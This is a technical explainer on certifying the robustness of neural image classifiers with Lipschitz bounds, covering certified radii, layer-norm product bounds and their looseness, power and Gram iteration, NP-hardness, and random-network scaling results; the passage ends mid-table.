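# Certified robustness from global Lipschitz bounds, and how tight the bounds stay as networks grow

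## What a Lipschitz bound proves about a classifier

A Lipschitz bound on a neural network is a proven limit on how far the network's output can move when its input moves by a given amount. For a classifier, the bound and one run of the network on an image (a forward pass) are enough to compute a distance within which no change to the image can alter the predicted class. This distance shrinks as the bound grows, and bounds that take little compute can be far above the network's true sensitivity, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Where the method is useful depends largely on the size of this excess and how it changes as networks get deeper and wider.

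### Adversarial perturbations and distances

The demand for such guarantees goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took correctly classified images and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network output another class. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and the changes are called adversarial perturbations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, credits Biggio and colleagues with independently demonstrating adversarial examples at about the same time.

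Such perturbations rarely arise by chance. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with perturbations whose root-mean-square size was about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Testing with noise therefore reveals little about the worst case, and testing with an attack algorithm can miss perturbations that the algorithm doesn't find.

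A guarantee needs a measure of distance. An image with d pixel values is a list of d numbers, and so is a perturbation δ. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), is the Euclidean length of that list. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of its largest single entry. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker may change every pixel by the full amount, while under an ℓ2 limit the attacker can make one large change to a single pixel or small changes to all of them. Lipschitz certificates for image classifiers mostly use ℓ2.

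### Global and local Lipschitz constants

A classifier with C classes computes C scores, the logits F₁(x), …, F_C(x), and predicts the class with the highest one. (A final step, softmax, usually turns the logits into probabilities. It preserves their order, so the analysis can stop before it.) The predicted label jumps at a decision boundary and cannot satisfy any continuity condition there, which is why the condition applies to the logits. They are L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

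‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂.

The network's global Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that satisfies the inequality. Any larger number also satisfies it. A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on the constant, however loose.

The global Lipschitz constant can equivalently be described as the network's steepest slope. The Jacobian of the network at x is the matrix of partial derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixel values. Its spectral norm, the largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which the network stretches a tiny step away from x. The global constant is the supremum of this norm over all inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note that this equivalence requires the inputs to form a convex set, and that for ReLU, the common activation function max(0, z), a generalised gradient must replace the ordinary one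 at the kink, z = 0.

The local Lipschitz constant at x is the same supremum, taken only over inputs within a stated distance of x. It never exceeds the global constant and may be much smaller. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), computing the global constant is often infeasible, and computing the local one exactly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for networks in general. In practice, certification therefore uses bounds on these constants.

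### From the bound to a certified radius

Suppose the network predicts class c at x. The margin m is the highest logit minus the second highest. To change the prediction, an attacker must raise the logit of some other class j above that of c, so we track the difference between the two logits, F_c − F_j.

When the input moves by δ, the logits change by a vector Δ whose length is at most L‖δ‖₂, by the Lipschitz condition. The difference F_c − F_j changes by Δ_c − Δ_j, which is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has one entry +1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the difference can fall by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. This worst case occurs when Δ lowers F_c and raises F_j by L‖δ‖₂/√2 each and leaves the other logits unchanged. The difference of any two logits is therefore √2·L-Lipschitz.

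At x itself, F_c − F_j is at least m for every rival j. It stays positive as long as √2·L‖δ‖₂ is below m, which means whenever

‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The proof holds for any L that is at least the true Lipschitz constant, so an overestimate only shrinks the radius, but an underestimate would invalidate the proof.

With a margin of 0.8 and L = 1, the radius is 0.8/1.414, or about 0.57. If the best proven bound is 100, the same margin gives a radius of only 0.0057, even when the true constant is 1. The margin alone is no evidence of robustness, because multiplying all logits by ten multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten and leaves the radius unchanged.

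The factor depends on the norm. Brau and colleagues give the general form m/(2^(1/q)·L), with 1/p + 1/q = 1, for inputs and logits both measured in the ℓp norm. In ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because both logits can move by the full L‖δ‖∞. For networks whose last layer is linear, a sharper ℓ2 version bounds the Lipschitz constant of all the earlier layers and multiplies it by ‖w_c − w_j‖₂, the distance between the weight vectors of the two classes being compared. It is sharper because it uses the distance for that pair instead of a worst case over all pairs.

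The certificate took about five years to develop. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the constant of each layer in AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, and noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not imply that they exist. They derived no guarantee for individual images. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave what they describe as the first such guarantee, using slopes near the image instead of a global constant. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, then proved the √2 formula for global bounds and trained networks to make its radii useful.

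### Stability, correctness and certified robust accuracy

The certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Even a useless classifier that gives every image the same label has an unlimited certified radius.

Measuring correctness as well as stability requires a test set with known labels. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at a radius ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. At ε = 0 this is the clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed images. At larger ε, CRA is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, since a prediction can be stable even when the Lipschitz bound is too large to prove it. For a new, unlabeled image, the certificate guarantees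 only that the prediction is stable within the certified radius.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, the usual radius is 36/255, or about 0.141, in ℓ2 with pixel values scaled to [0, 1]. This allows a change of 36 steps (out of 255) in one colour value of one pixel, or about 0.65 of a step in all 3,072 values at once. The radius comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), whose ℓ2 experiments used a ball meant to have roughly the same volume as an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, by the rule ε₂ = √(d/π)·ε∞. The rule gives 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. But the ℓ2 norm counts each pixel's three colour values separately, which would make d 3,072 and the radius about 62.5/255. The standard radius is therefore best treated as a convention for comparing results.

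There are several alternatives to Lipschitz certification. Adversarial training fits the network to perturbations that an attack algorithm finds during training. This can make the network much harder to fool, but it proves nothing about perturbations the attack missed. Exact verification encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints for a solver. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and recent verifiers mostly solve a relaxed version. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the network's outputs. It works with any network, but it needs many forward passes and its guarantee holds only with high probability. After a change of scale, the smoothed classifier also obeys a Lipschitz bound, which depends only on the noise level. A global Lipschitz bound on the network itself gives a deterministic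 guarantee. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) notes that certifying each image then takes almost no extra computation, because the bound is ready in advance. The effort goes into designing and training a network whose bound is small.

Brau and colleagues show why that effort is necessary with two networks and one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56, a convolutional network 56 layers deep, has a margin of 10.2 on the image, but a change of about 0.07 is enough to switch its predicted class. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose layers can never increase the distance between two inputs, has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. By the √2 formula, that radius corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34, one thirtieth of the ResNet's. A tighter bound could not certify the ResNet beyond 0.07, because its prediction actually changes at that distance. Dividing its margin by √2 · 0.07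 puts the true Lipschitz constant of its logits at 100 or more. This is a single image from an explanatory figure, so it doesn't show how the networks compare on average, but it shows that a small certificate sometimes reflects real fragility.

### Two sources of pessimism

Often, though, the certified radius is much smaller than the distance to the nearest change of class. This can happen because the proven bound exceeds the true constant. The looseness of a bound is its ratio to the true constant, and a bound is tight when this ratio is near 1. Multiplying the constants of the layers takes the least computation, but the resulting bound for the whole network is typically far too high. A better computation can fix this without changing the network.

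The other cause of an overly small certified radius is that the global constant, even when known exactly, is the steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from the image x. Suppose the sign of a single score decides between two classes, and the score's slope is at most 1 within a distance of 5 from x but reaches its maximum of 50 far away. If the score at x is 1, the nearest change of class is at least 1 away, but the global constant certifies a radius of only 1/50 = 0.02. The remedy is to use a local constant or a network whose slope varies less.

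Hein and Andriushchenko use a local Lipschitz bound because, they argue, the ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and those transitions would determine the global constant. Their theorem takes a ball of radius R around the image x, bounds the slope of each difference F_c − F_j inside the ball, and divides the difference at x by that bound. The guaranteed radius cannot exceed R, because the slope bound may fail outside the ball, but a larger ball can include steeper regions that weaken the guarantee. They therefore search for the R that gives the largest guaranteed radius.

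On networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, their local guarantees were up to eight times as large as the global ones. Without regularisation, the global radius averaged 0.69 times the local one on MNIST and 0.22 times on CIFAR-10. The lowest average, 0.13, came from a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout (which randomly switches off units during training). These ratios mix the two causes. The global figure was a product of two norms, so some of the eightfold gain may be looseness. The same caution applies to a larger gap in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), where a trivial bound was about 3.07 × 10¹⁰. Certified local bounds there, on shrinking regions around a point, came close to the gradient norm at that point, which is the lowest value a valid bound can take.

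Tsuzuku and colleagues separated the causes of the gap between the certified radius and the smallest adversarial perturbation. For each image, they compared four quantities that in theory never decrease from one to the next: the margin divided by the proven bound, by the global constant and by the local constant (each adjusted for the √2 or its equivalent), and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. They estimated the ratios between consecutive quantities on a small convolutional MNIST network, both with ordinary training and with their own method, which trains for large certified radii.

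| Tsuzuku and colleagues, MNIST | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Proven bound ÷ global constant (looseness) | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant ÷ local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Smallest perturbation found ÷ radius from local constant | 1.82 | 1.15 |
| Median certified radius (ℓ2) | 0.012 | 1.02 |

In the ordinary network, nearly all of the shortfall comes from looseness in the bound. Using the exact global constant would have raised the median radius from 0.012 to roughly 0.5, and using local constants instead would have added little. Tsuzuku and colleagues could not compute the exact constants, so they used the largest gradients they could find, which are lower limits on those constants. The true looseness may therefore be smaller than 39.9. Their attack may also have missed the smallest perturbations.

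Training reduced both kinds of pessimism. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* suggests that the second may have shrunk because training for a small global constant evens out the steepness of the function until local and global constants are similar. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) works out the limiting case, in which the local constant is the same everywhere and the two methods certify exactly the same points.

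Hein and Andriushchenko expected global bounds to be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. The factor of 39.9 supports this expectation for networks trained without regard to the bound, but the factor of 1.42 is evidence against it for networks trained with the bound, though that factor comes from a network of only a few layers.

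## Multiplying the constants of the layers

A feed-forward network applies its layers one after another, and for most layers a Lipschitz constant is easy to find. Multiplying these constants gives the product bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. The calculation needs only the weights and takes seconds, even for networks whose true constant nobody can compute.

### Composition and residual connections

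Suppose a layer f has constant Lip(f) and the next layer g has constant Lip(g). If two inputs are a distance d apart, the outputs of f are at most Lip(f)·d apart, and g can stretch that distance by at most a further factor Lip(g). With g ∘ f standing for f followed by g, the composition rule is

Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f).

Applying it layer by layer gives the product bound for a network of any depth.

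A dense layer computes Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a bias vector b. The bias cancels in the difference of two outputs, so in Euclidean distance the layer's constant is the spectral norm of W. ReLU and tanh have constant 1, so they leave the product of the layers' constants unchanged. Luo and colleagues correct the sigmoid function's constant from 1, the value given in earlier work, to 1/4. They give about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so twelve GELU layers multiply the bound by about 4.3. For distances in other norms, *MaxGain* (2018) lists the largest absolute column sum of W for ℓ1 and the largest absolute row sum for ℓ∞, both of which take a single pass over the matrix, while the spectral norm takes more computation.

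Residual networks add the input of a block to its output. Such a block computes x + φ(x), where the branch φ usually contains a few convolutions. When two functions are added, their output changes add too, and by the triangle inequality the constant of the sum is at most the sum of the constants. The identity has constant 1, so

Lip(x + φ(x)) ≤ 1 + Lip(φ).

The extra 1 makes the bound very large in a deep network. With 50 blocks whose branches have constant 0.5, the bound is 1.5⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁸, even though every branch at least halves distances. The true constant depends on whether the branches add to their inputs or partly cancel them. If φ(x) = x/2 in every block, each block multiplies its input by 1.5 and the bound is exact. If φ(x) = −x/2, each block halves its input and the true constant is 0.5⁵⁰, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The sum rule gives both networks the same bound because their branches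 have the same constant.

For networks with arbitrary skip connections, Luo and colleagues prove a bound that sums, over all paths from input to output, the product of the constants along each path. The 50 blocks above contain 2⁵⁰ paths, about 10¹⁵, since a path can take either the branch or the skip at each block. Luo and colleagues also propose cutting the network at points that every path crosses and multiplying the bounds of the pieces, which they describe as significantly tighter. But if each piece is bounded by its own path sum, the product equals the full path sum by the distributive law (1.5⁵⁰ here), and cutting only avoids enumerating every path through the whole network. Scaman and Virmaux's *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) avoids this enumeration with AutoLip, an algorithm that goes forward through the network's graph of operations and updates a bound at each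 one.

### Power iteration for a dense matrix

The standard way to find the spectral norm of a matrix W is power iteration:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Wv and scale it to length 1. Call the result u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and scale it to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then take ‖Wv‖₂ as the estimate.

The vector v is a combination of the right singular vectors of W, the perpendicular input directions that W stretches by its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Before rescaling, one round multiplies the component along the i-th direction by σᵢ². The component along the most stretched direction therefore grows relative to the others, and v turns towards it. The second component shrinks relative to the first by a factor of (σ₂/σ₁)² per round, which is fast if the two singular values are far apart. But if σ₂/σ₁ is 0.99, shrinking the second component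 a thousandfold relative to the first takes about 344 rounds.

Each round takes two multiplications of a matrix by a vector. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 34 million scalar multiplications, whereas a full singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds all singular values at once, takes on the order of 4,096³, or 69 billion. However, the estimate approaches the norm from below, because ‖Wv‖₂ cannot exceed the norm when v has length 1. If the run stops early, the estimate is too small, and a certificate based on it can be false.

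### Convolutions as structured matrices

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, over an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This operation is linear, so a matrix can represent it. If the input and output each have 64 channels, and each channel is a 32 × 32 grid of values, the input has 65,536 entries and the matrix has about 4.3 billion. With a 3 × 3 kernel, every entry in the matrix is either zero or a copy of one of the kernel's 36,864 weights.

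Power iteration does not require writing out this matrix. Scaman and Virmaux note that the product it uses, WᵀWx, is the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖₂², where f is the layer, so any deep learning library can compute it by automatic differentiation.

Rearranging the kernel itself into a small matrix and taking the norm of that matrix is a shortcut that can give a value far from the layer's Lipschitz constant. For one channel and a 3 × 3 kernel of ones, the rearranged kernel is a list of nine ones, with norm 3. But on an image of constant brightness, the convolution adds nine equal values at each position (ignoring the edges) and so multiplies the image by 9.

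Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to compute all the singular values of a convolutional layer exactly, assuming circular padding. Where the kernel extends past the edge of an image, circular padding takes the missing pixels from the opposite edge, as if the image wrapped around. Shifting a wave on a wrapped image only changes its phase. Since a convolution is a weighted sum of shifted copies of the image, it multiplies each wave by a complex number, the kernel's Fourier coefficient at that wave's frequency. With one channel, the singular values of the layer are therefore the magnitudes of the kernel's Fourier coefficients. For the kernel of ones, the largest coefficient is 9, at frequency zero.

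With m input and m output channels, each frequency has an m × m matrix of the kernel's Fourier coefficients, which describes how waves of that frequency mix between channels. Waves of different frequencies don't mix, so for an n × n image, which has n² frequencies, the singular values of the layer are those of the n² matrices taken together. The spectral norm is the largest of these values. The calculation takes two lines of NumPy, one for the Fourier transforms and one for the SVDs.

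The running time of Sedghi and colleagues' method grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for an SVD of the full matrix. For the 32 × 32 layer with 64 channels (n = 32, m = 64), the method is about a million times faster, ignoring constant factors. Szegedy and colleagues had already used a Fourier formula for the largest singular value in 2013. Their formula also covers convolutions that skip positions, which Sedghi and colleagues' method does not.

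Most practical layers pad with zeros instead of wrapping around, and Sedghi and colleagues describe circular padding as an approximation to them. A certificate needs an upper bound on the layer's spectral norm, but the circular norm can be too low. For example, if a kernel subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour in a row of three, the norm is √3, about 1.73, with circular padding but about 1.80 with zero padding. If we surround the image with enough zeros that nothing wraps onto it, the circular norm on the larger grid is a valid bound, because the wrapped convolution then gives the zero-padded result after cropping, and neither adding zeros nor cropping increases distances. In the example, a row of four gives a bound of 2. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) instead adjusts the circular singular values to approximate those of layers without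 wrapping, and *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) treats both kinds of padding.

### Gram iteration, an approach from above

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) replaced power iteration with a method that gives an upper bound at every step. The method starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This norm equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest singular value.

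The method repeatedly replaces the matrix G by its Gram matrix G\*G, where G\* is the conjugate transpose (for real matrices, simply the transpose). Each replacement squares every singular value, so the largest one increasingly dominates the sum. Counting the original matrix as G⁽¹⁾, the bound at step t is

‖G⁽ᵗ⁾‖_F^(2^(1−t)) = (σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t) ≥ σ₁.

The outer exponent undoes the squaring. The diagonal matrix diag(3, 2) has spectral norm 3. For this matrix, the two methods give the following values when power iteration starts from a vector with equal components.

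| Step | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

The formula also gives a limit on the error in advance. For a matrix with r singular values, the sum is at most r times its largest term, so the bound is at most r^(1/2^t) times the norm. With r = 64 and t = 10, the bound is at most 0.4% above the norm, however close together the singular values are.

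For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on the small matrices of all frequencies in parallel and take the largest result. They rescale the matrices at every step to keep repeated squaring from exceeding the computer's numeric range, then restore the scale at the end. In their comparison, Gram iteration matched the reference value to numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

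These counts make Gram iteration look somewhat more efficient than it is, because each of its steps multiplies two matrices. On a 64 × 64 matrix, 12 steps take about as many multiplications as 384 rounds of power iteration. For a convolution, the total grows as n²m³, the same order as the SVDs of Sedghi and colleagues, but Gram iteration runs faster because graphics processors handle batches of matrix products well. It also needs the matrix itself, whereas power iteration needs only the matrix's products with vectors. The upper bound holds for circular padding, so the caution about zero-padded layers still applies.

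### The layer norms of AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds for the five convolutional and three dense layers of AlexNet.

| Layer of AlexNet | Bound found by Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 |
| Dense 1 | 3.12 |
| Dense 2 | 4 |
| Dense 3 | 4 |

No single layer has an especially large constant, but the product is about 7.9 × 10⁵. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 9 × 10⁻⁶, more than 400 times smaller than one brightness step (1/255) in one colour value of one pixel.

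This product leaves out the normalisation layers, for which Szegedy and colleagues derived a separate bound that is not in the table. They also took the constant of max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, to be 1. That is correct if the windows do not overlap. But AlexNet's windows are three pixels wide and two pixels apart, so one value can be the maximum of four windows, and the layer can double the distance between two inputs. AlexNet has three such layers, so a valid bound needs a further factor of up to 8.

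Szegedy and colleagues concluded that instability can arise as early as the first convolution, whose bound is above 1, and suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. They also found that the same adversarial image often fools networks trained separately, which the table could not explain.

Later product-type bounds for AlexNet vary widely. Scaman and Virmaux obtained 3.62 × 10⁷, using different trained weights. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives 2.51 × 10³ for another trained copy, and 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogleNet, a deeper image classifier. The weights and calculations differ, so the spread between these figures does not show how loose the bounds are. Scaman and Virmaux thought their own figure was probably well above the true constant, but they had no way to check.

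### Why the product overshoots

The product bound is exact only if every layer stretches the same input change as much as it can. Usually, a layer maps the direction it stretches most to a direction that the next layer stretches much less.

The product bound can be loose even for two linear layers. Suppose the first is diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next is diag(0.1, 10), which does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the bound is 100 times too large. Without an activation between the layers, multiplying the matrices before taking the norm gives the exact constant.

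An activation function prevents this, because which units it lets through depends on the input. A small example is the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two units. Each layer has norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the true constant is 1, since the slope of |x| is 1 or −1. The first layer's √2 requires both units to pass on a change in x, and the last layer's √2 requires both units to change by equal amounts in the same direction. Neither happens for any x other than 0, because exactly one unit is active.

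The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1, but it has the same layer norms as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and therefore the same bound of 2. That bound would be exact if both units could be active at once, because their slopes would add up to 2. A method that lets each unit switch on or off independently therefore still gives 2 for this function, although it gives the correct value of 1 for |x|, where the two slopes have opposite signs. To get both right, a method must work out which combinations of active units can occur.

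Scaman and Virmaux show that, in general, for a network of dense layers, the product of the layers' constants is exact only if, at every activation, the pattern of active units turns the direction of greatest output from one layer into the direction that the next layer stretches most. Switching units on and off can rotate a vector by only a limited amount, so each layer tends to add its own factor of overestimation, and these factors multiply with depth.

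### Exact computation is NP-hard

Computing the constant exactly would avoid the overshoot, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that this is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers of weights. This means no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all such networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

The proof builds a network whose Lipschitz constant is the answer to a problem already known to be hard. The last layer adds up the hidden units, so wherever the network is differentiable, its gradient is the sum of the rows of the first weight matrix M₁ whose units are active. Scaman and Virmaux choose M₁ to have linearly independent rows, so every combination of active and inactive units occurs for some input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding up some of the rows.

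Let σₖ be 1 if the choice includes row k and 0 if not. The squared length of the sum is then σᵀHσ, with H = M₁M₁ᵀ. Maximising an expression of this form when each σₖ can take any value between 0 and 1 is a known NP-hard problem. Because the expression is convex, it reaches its maximum over the cube at a corner, where every σₖ is 0 or 1. An algorithm for the exact Lipschitz constant would therefore also solve the NP-hard problem. Trying every choice is feasible only for small networks, since 100 hidden units already allow about 10³⁰ choices.

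Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. Luo and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Jordan and Dimakis that efficient approximation is also impossible in general under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Both results concern the worst case over all networks, and particular networks can be much easier. For networks with up to about five inputs, a search over a grid of points estimates the Lipschitz constant accurately, and Scaman and Virmaux used such searches to measure how far product bounds lie above the true value.

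## How the gap grows with depth, width and input dimension

The layers' factors of overestimation multiply, so the size of a typical factor determines whether a deep network's product bound is a few times too high or too high to be useful. Probability theory gives fairly exact estimates of this size for networks with random weights, which is where training usually starts. Measurements on trained networks show how well these estimates hold after training.

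### Products of random matrices

One random model of a network has K layers, each an N × N matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1/N, where N is large. Without activation functions, the true Lipschitz constant of the K layers is the spectral norm of the product of their matrices.

Each such matrix W preserves squared length on average, because each of the N entries of Wx has variance ‖x‖²/N. The spectral norm is larger because it measures the stretch in the direction that W stretches most. For large N it approaches 2, so the product bound approaches 2^K.

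The norm of the product grows far more slowly. A Gaussian matrix has no preferred directions, so the first matrix maps the direction it doubles to a random one. In high dimensions, this random direction is almost perpendicular to the one that the second matrix stretches most, and the second matrix hardly changes its length. An input chosen to suit the first matrix alone therefore grows by a factor of about 2 in total, however many matrices follow. The best input grows somewhat more, with a smaller gain at the first matrix but moderate gains at later ones.

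Random matrix theory gives the exact limit. Let s₁, …, s_N be the singular values of the product. As N grows, the average of sᵢ^(2m) over all of them tends to a Fuss–Catalan number,

(1/(Km + 1)) · C((K + 1)m, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. As in Gram iteration, a high power lets the largest singular value dominate, so the m-th root of this average approaches the largest squared singular value as m increases. By Stirling's formula, the m-th root of the binomial coefficient tends to (K + 1)^(K+1)/K^K, while the m-th root of the fraction in front tends to 1. (A further theorem rules out stray singular values above this limit.) The norm of the product therefore tends to

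√((K + 1)^(K+1) / K^K).

For K = 1 this is √4 = 2, as expected. For large K it is close to √(e(K + 1)), with e ≈ 2.718, so the true constant grows only like the square root of the depth.

| Number of matrices K | Product bound 2^K | Norm of the product | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.60 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.86 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.34 | 192 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 11.7 | 9.6 × 10¹³ |

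The limit holds for a fixed K as N grows, so the table describes networks that are much wider than they are deep.

### Adding ReLU

On average, ReLU removes half the squared length of a random signal. He initialisation, the usual choice of starting weights, makes up for this by doubling the variance of the weights to 2/N. A layer followed by ReLU then has a mean squared gain of 1 again, but the spectral norm of its matrix rises to 2√2, or about 2.83. Ten such layers have a product bound of 32,768.

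At any one input, a ReLU network acts as a product of its weight matrices with the rows of the inactive units set to zero. This product is hard to analyse because which units are active depends on the weights of all earlier layers. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for an input fixed in advance, replacing the activation pattern with independent coin flips doesn't change the distribution of the norm. About half the units in each layer are then active. Deleting the others leaves N/2 × N/2 matrices whose entries have variance 2/N, the reciprocal of their dimension. These are the matrices in the table, except that the first one keeps all N of its inputs. The slope at a fixed input therefore grows only like √K.

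The global constant can be larger than the slope at a typical input, because some inputs may have unusually favourable activation patterns. With one square layer, the matrix is almost surely invertible, so some input activates every unit and the constant equals the matrix's norm of 2.83, compared with a slope of about 2.41 at a typical input. In a deeper network, the constant can reach the product bound only if a single input lines up the most stretched directions at every layer. The constant's growth per layer therefore lies between the mean gain of 1 and the norm of 2.83, but the argument so far does not determine where.

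### Theorems on random ReLU networks

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, consider networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N units and one output. The hidden weights have variance 2/N and the output weights have variance 1. For one hidden layer, they prove that, with high probability, the Lipschitz constant is between √d/(4√2) and C√d, where C is a fixed number. The result holds for almost any width and any distribution of the biases.

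The network's Lipschitz constant grows with the number of inputs, d, rather than the number of hidden units, N. The output weights form a vector of length about √N, but near any given input the hidden layer can only move in d directions. A random vector of length √N has a component of length only about √d within a given d-dimensional space. The product bound uses the full length of the output weights, so it comes to about √2·(√N + √d). The slope at a typical input is about √d, and the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as that slope, so the bound exceeds the constant by a factor of at most about √2·(1 + √(N/d)). This factor is about 16 when there are a hundred times as many hidden units as inputs.

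For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √d when the width is at least of order d·L². Their upper bound on the expected constant is

C · (2√2)^L · √L · √(ln(eN/(d + 1))) · √d.

The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor that is exponential in depth and logarithmic in width. The factor (2√2)^L comes from multiplying L layer norms, so the theorem left open whether the Lipschitz constant itself grows exponentially with depth.

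For wide networks without biases, it does not. Dirksen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that both have the order

√(d · ln(eL)), where ln(eL) = 1 + ln L.

Going from 1 hidden layer to 100 multiplies this expression by only about 2.4. The exponential gap between the earlier bounds was an artifact of the proofs, as was the dependence on width.

The earlier proof relied on counting the activation patterns a network can have. Dirksen and colleagues instead use the similarity between nearby inputs, which activate almost the same units in every layer and so have almost equal slopes. Controlling the slope on a fine grid of inputs is therefore enough. If the grid has M points, ln M is roughly d·ln L, up to constants, and the largest of M Gaussian quantities grows like √(ln M), which gives the order √(d·ln L).

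The product bound is loose because it multiplies the layers' norms, so a better proof cannot tighten it. Dirksen and colleagues also show that in sufficiently wide networks, the hidden layers together have a Lipschitz constant below a fixed number at any depth. With ten hidden layers and a width far above d, the product of their norms is about √2 · 2.83⁹, or 16,384. Each additional hidden layer multiplies the bound by 2.83, while the true constant stays of the same order.

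With biases, the upper and lower bounds do not yet match. For common bias distributions, such as a fixed Gaussian with mean zero, the best upper bound is of order √d·(√L + √(ln N)), while the lower bound is still √(d·ln(eL)). Without biases, the slope depends only on the direction of the input, so a grid on a sphere is enough. With biases, this holds only approximately, and only beyond a radius that grows like 3^L in the proof. The √L term comes from covering the ball inside that radius, because the logarithm of the number of grid points required grows in proportion to L. The true constant may well be smaller than the upper bound, but it cannot fall below that of the same network without biases, because the biases become negligible for very large inputs.

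Certificates can also be small because the global Lipschitz constant far exceeds the slope near the image. The theorems limit this effect in random networks. At any fixed nonzero input, the slope is of order √d, and the global constant exceeds it by a factor of order √(ln(eL)) at most. A product-based certificate would therefore be too small almost entirely because the product overestimates the global constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that this was also the main cause in their ordinarily trained MNIST network.

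However, the theorems apply only to extremely wide networks. The upper bound for networks without biases assumes that the width N is at least C·d·L⁴·ln²(eL). For CIFAR-10 images and ten hidden layers, that is more than 300 million units per layer, before multiplying by the unspecified constant C. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks of ordinary size, including those whose layers are no wider than the input.

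### Width and the scaling of the weights

Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, seem to contradict these results. They conclude that both upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a random network grow as a power of the width and exponentially with the depth, if the weights are large enough. This condition explains the disagreement, because they give every weight the same variance regardless of width, which is 1 in their simulations.

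| Variance of the entries of an N × N layer | Spectral norm | Typical gain | Norm ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
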